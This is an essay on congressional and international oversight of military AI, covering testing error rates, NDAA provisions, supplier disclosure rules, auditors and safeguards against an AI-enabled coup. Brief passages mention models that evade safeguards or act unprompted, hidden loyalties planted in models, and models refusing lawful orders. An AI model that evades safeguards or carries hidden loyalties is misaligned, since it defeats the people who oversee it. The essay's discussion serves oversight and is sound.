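Committees can't get error rates that nobody has measured, and the few published ones show why they matter. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were right 84% of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats only 25% of the time because the test footage was shot from a different angle than its training data. Newer models may do much better, but a commander planning a winter operation would still want to know their error rate in snow.

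The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for finding such problems and oversees the testing of 268 weapons systems. Defense Secretary Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub want the office to expand, test more AI and keep publishing unclassified annual reports. Realistic tests would delay some systems, and publishing a specific weakness, such as the one involving snow, would help an enemy exploit it. The office could keep such details secret and still publish whether it had tested a system and whether the system passed.

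Testing also needs to be independent of suppliers. The Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, one of its language model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models, and industry leaders have asked it to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the self-regulation that American aviation authorities allowed Boeing before two fatal crashes.

Their other recommendations for Congress include:

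- time limits on the "urgent military need" exception that lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review
- certified cost data for contracts above $750,000, down from $10 million
- a ban on buying personal data that an agency would otherwise need a warrant to collect
- technical experts who work for Congress, which has depended more on industry since it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment

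The data ban would address much of Anthropic's concern about surveillance, and would bind every supplier and agency. None of the four measures would reveal to an enemy how a weapon performs. Some of the report's advice to the White House is out of date, because President Trump replaced the memorandum that the advice was meant to strengthen. But the overdue policy on how agencies govern AI could still include the report's proposal to limit waivers from safeguards to one year.

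Toh and Mullins go further, arguing that the government should build and maintain more of the technology itself, starting with the data systems that feed the models. They would still let it buy commercial products, and they accept that rebuilding expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first. Data is a sensible place to start because it is much of what ties the military to Maven. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's own system, MARS, has taken eight years so far, and the Pentagon would be competing with AI companies for engineers.

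### What Congress is considering

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put several of these ideas into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the text largely follows a Democratic proposal, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and define human judgment more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.

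The draft would also require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Investigators would need these records after a strike like the one on the Iranian school. A separate repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft has large gaps. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also wouldn't stop a faulty model from shaping the warning that a human officer reads. Deeks's ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control would protect against more. The testing office would have to ensure that systems work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The committee broadly supports lethal autonomous weapons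 and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

According to MeriTalk, the House bill also had a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for getting new models onto the Pentagon's platforms faster. The two chambers therefore agreed on the idea of an incident register. This is probably the easiest reform to accept, because it reveals little outside the department and helps the military fix its own software.

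Both bills also addressed lock-in. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that each made "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share a contractor's technical data with another company doing government work, so it needn't go back to the original supplier for every repair. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't settle how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers. That could leave out Maven, because the Pentagon has treated its licences as commercial.

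None of this is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two versions still differed, so the AI rules could change before a final vote. If those rules are dropped, last year's defence act will remain, which includes a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

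*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, any sabotage or unauthorised access, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted.

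The companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and a flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of knowing it was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These rules would help address Deeks's concern that companies may be careless or untruthful with the government.

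However, the companies would report to the Pentagon, and the bill's reporting duties cover their conduct rather than the military's. A supplier also can't report misuse if it can't see how commanders use its model. The bill needs to make clear whether its threshold applies to a contract's ceiling or to the money committed. The $200 million ceilings of the four frontier contracts of July 2025 would exceed the threshold, but the money the Pentagon has committed to them might not.

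### Would the White House accord's auditors see classified use?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that they have until the end of the month to do so, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors may therefore start before they have a common standard to apply.

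Auditors hired by AI companies would probably see very little classified use. Such auditors can normally examine what the company knows, and Anthropic could not read military users' prompts even when Claude was the only model on the classified networks. OpenAI's cleared engineers may know more, but they can't pass secrets to an auditor without government permission. The Pentagon would have to clear the auditors, open its logs to them and decide who could read their findings.

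The accord also leaves out four of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified list: Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection. Palantir hasn't signed either. Auditors could still do useful work before delivery, such as checking a company's security or whether it tested the military version of a model as carefully as the public one.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Reporting laws help only if the executive obeys them, and a leader planning a coup would not. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, therefore proposes safeguards that would make AI harder to misuse.

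One safeguard is to give several independent bodies access to the most capable AI. An inspector general with a frontier model could search millions of log entries for orders that bypassed the usual officials. Legislators and courts could use their own models to check the executive's claims. Wider access would mean more accounts, and perhaps more copies of the models, to protect from spies. The models would also have to run on systems that the president's appointees couldn't switch off, or these bodies would lose access when they most needed it.

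Another safeguard is to audit models for hidden loyalties. Since questioning a model often isn't enough to find them, auditors would need its training data and a record of everyone who had changed it. Developers guard both as trade secrets. The Pentagon would also have to let auditors examine its own modifications and repeat the audit after each one, since someone could add a loyalty after the model had passed. That would slow updates, perhaps by too much in a war. As a compromise, the Pentagon could release urgent updates first and have them audited within days.

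Developers could also train models to follow the law rather than whoever gives the orders. A soldier's duty to disobey covers only clearly unlawful orders, and a model's duty could be just as narrow. A model that judged every legal question for itself would sometimes refuse proper orders. Limiting refusals to a short list of acts, such as helping to arrest legislators or cancel an election, would cause fewer problems. If Congress wrote the list, elected representatives rather than a company would set the limits.

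Anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it to remove its refusals, so the refusals need protection from insiders. A military could require officials from two separate offices to approve every change, much as nuclear forces don't let one person launch a missile alone. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these measures would stop a determined president with loyal technicians. But they would increase the number of people who had to cooperate, a number that AI might otherwise reduce.

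### What governments have promised each other

The United States tried to set an international example in February 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024 almost 60 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. The endorsing states agreed to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch them off.

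The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. It calls for methods and data that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but it gives other governments, and even the state's own legislature, no right to see them. An early version also promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped this.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has included more countries but lost the most powerful ones.

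| Meeting | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states backed a general call to action | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 backed a more detailed blueprint, including human control over nuclear decisions | Joined | Refused |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present backed a set of principles | Refused | Refused |

The text from A Coruña, in Spain, encourages states to share information about national oversight where this is consistent with their security, so each government decides how much to share. The wording can't fully explain the fall in support, because the text was still voluntary. The American refusal fits the Trump administration's general dislike of international AI rules, and other governments may have seen less reason to commit without the leading powers.

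In December 2024, 159 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. A year later, more than 160 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it, having voted for a similar text in 2024. These resolutions are not binding, but they put governments' positions on record, which can help to form customary law.

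In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made one narrower promise, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Deeks doubts that states will agree on rules for national security AI. Patel largely shares her doubts but says that norms often take decades to develop. The UN adopted a treaty on civil and political rights 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the treaty took another ten years to come into force. Frontier models change every few months, so rules for a particular kind of model could be obsolete before anyone ratified them, while rules about human responsibility would stay relevant for longer.

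### Small steps and hard verification

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring agreed limits on what states can build. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested several for AI, including an agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near a rival's forces, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such an agreement is partly verifiable, because a ship's captain who knows nothing about an uncrewed boat's software can still see whether it keeps its distance.

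Limits on the models themselves are much harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biological weapons, which a 1972 convention banned without creating a formal inspection system. Countries have negotiated for decades without adding one, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons and because so many private laboratories can do it. Fujimoto and Benz expect software to be even harder to verify.

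One proposal is to monitor the computing power that states use for military AI. Computing power is at least measurable, and restricting the checks to military systems would leave civilian research alone. But the Pentagon's language models are mostly commercial products, trained for civilian customers before the military gets them, so monitors who looked only at military data centres would miss most of that training.

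Besides the worry that openness exposes weaknesses, some opponents of arms control argue that agreements can upset a balance of power that was preventing war, or that they can't change the conflicting interests that cause wars. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. If agreements are too dangerous for now, they say, states should develop military AI cautiously and keep talking. This is a rather weak answer to a government that believes its rival won't be cautious.

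A better reply is that governments can choose what to disclose. Washington could tell Beijing which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, or which number to call after an accident, without revealing that a model performs poorly in snow. The neutron test used on Soviet missiles similarly let inspectors settle one question without fully inspecting the warhead. Oversight at home also needn't inform rivals, since a committee can receive error rates in a closed session. The information could leak, but Congress already accepts that risk when it oversees covert action.

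Some secrets may be worth giving up after an accident. If a faulty American drone struck a Chinese ship, the records of target selection that the Senate committee wants could help Washington show that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might suspect a forgery, but it would have less reason to if the two governments had already agreed what such records should contain and how to authenticate them. This is why Fujimoto and Benz want states to set up channels for explaining AI failures before deploying autonomous weapons.
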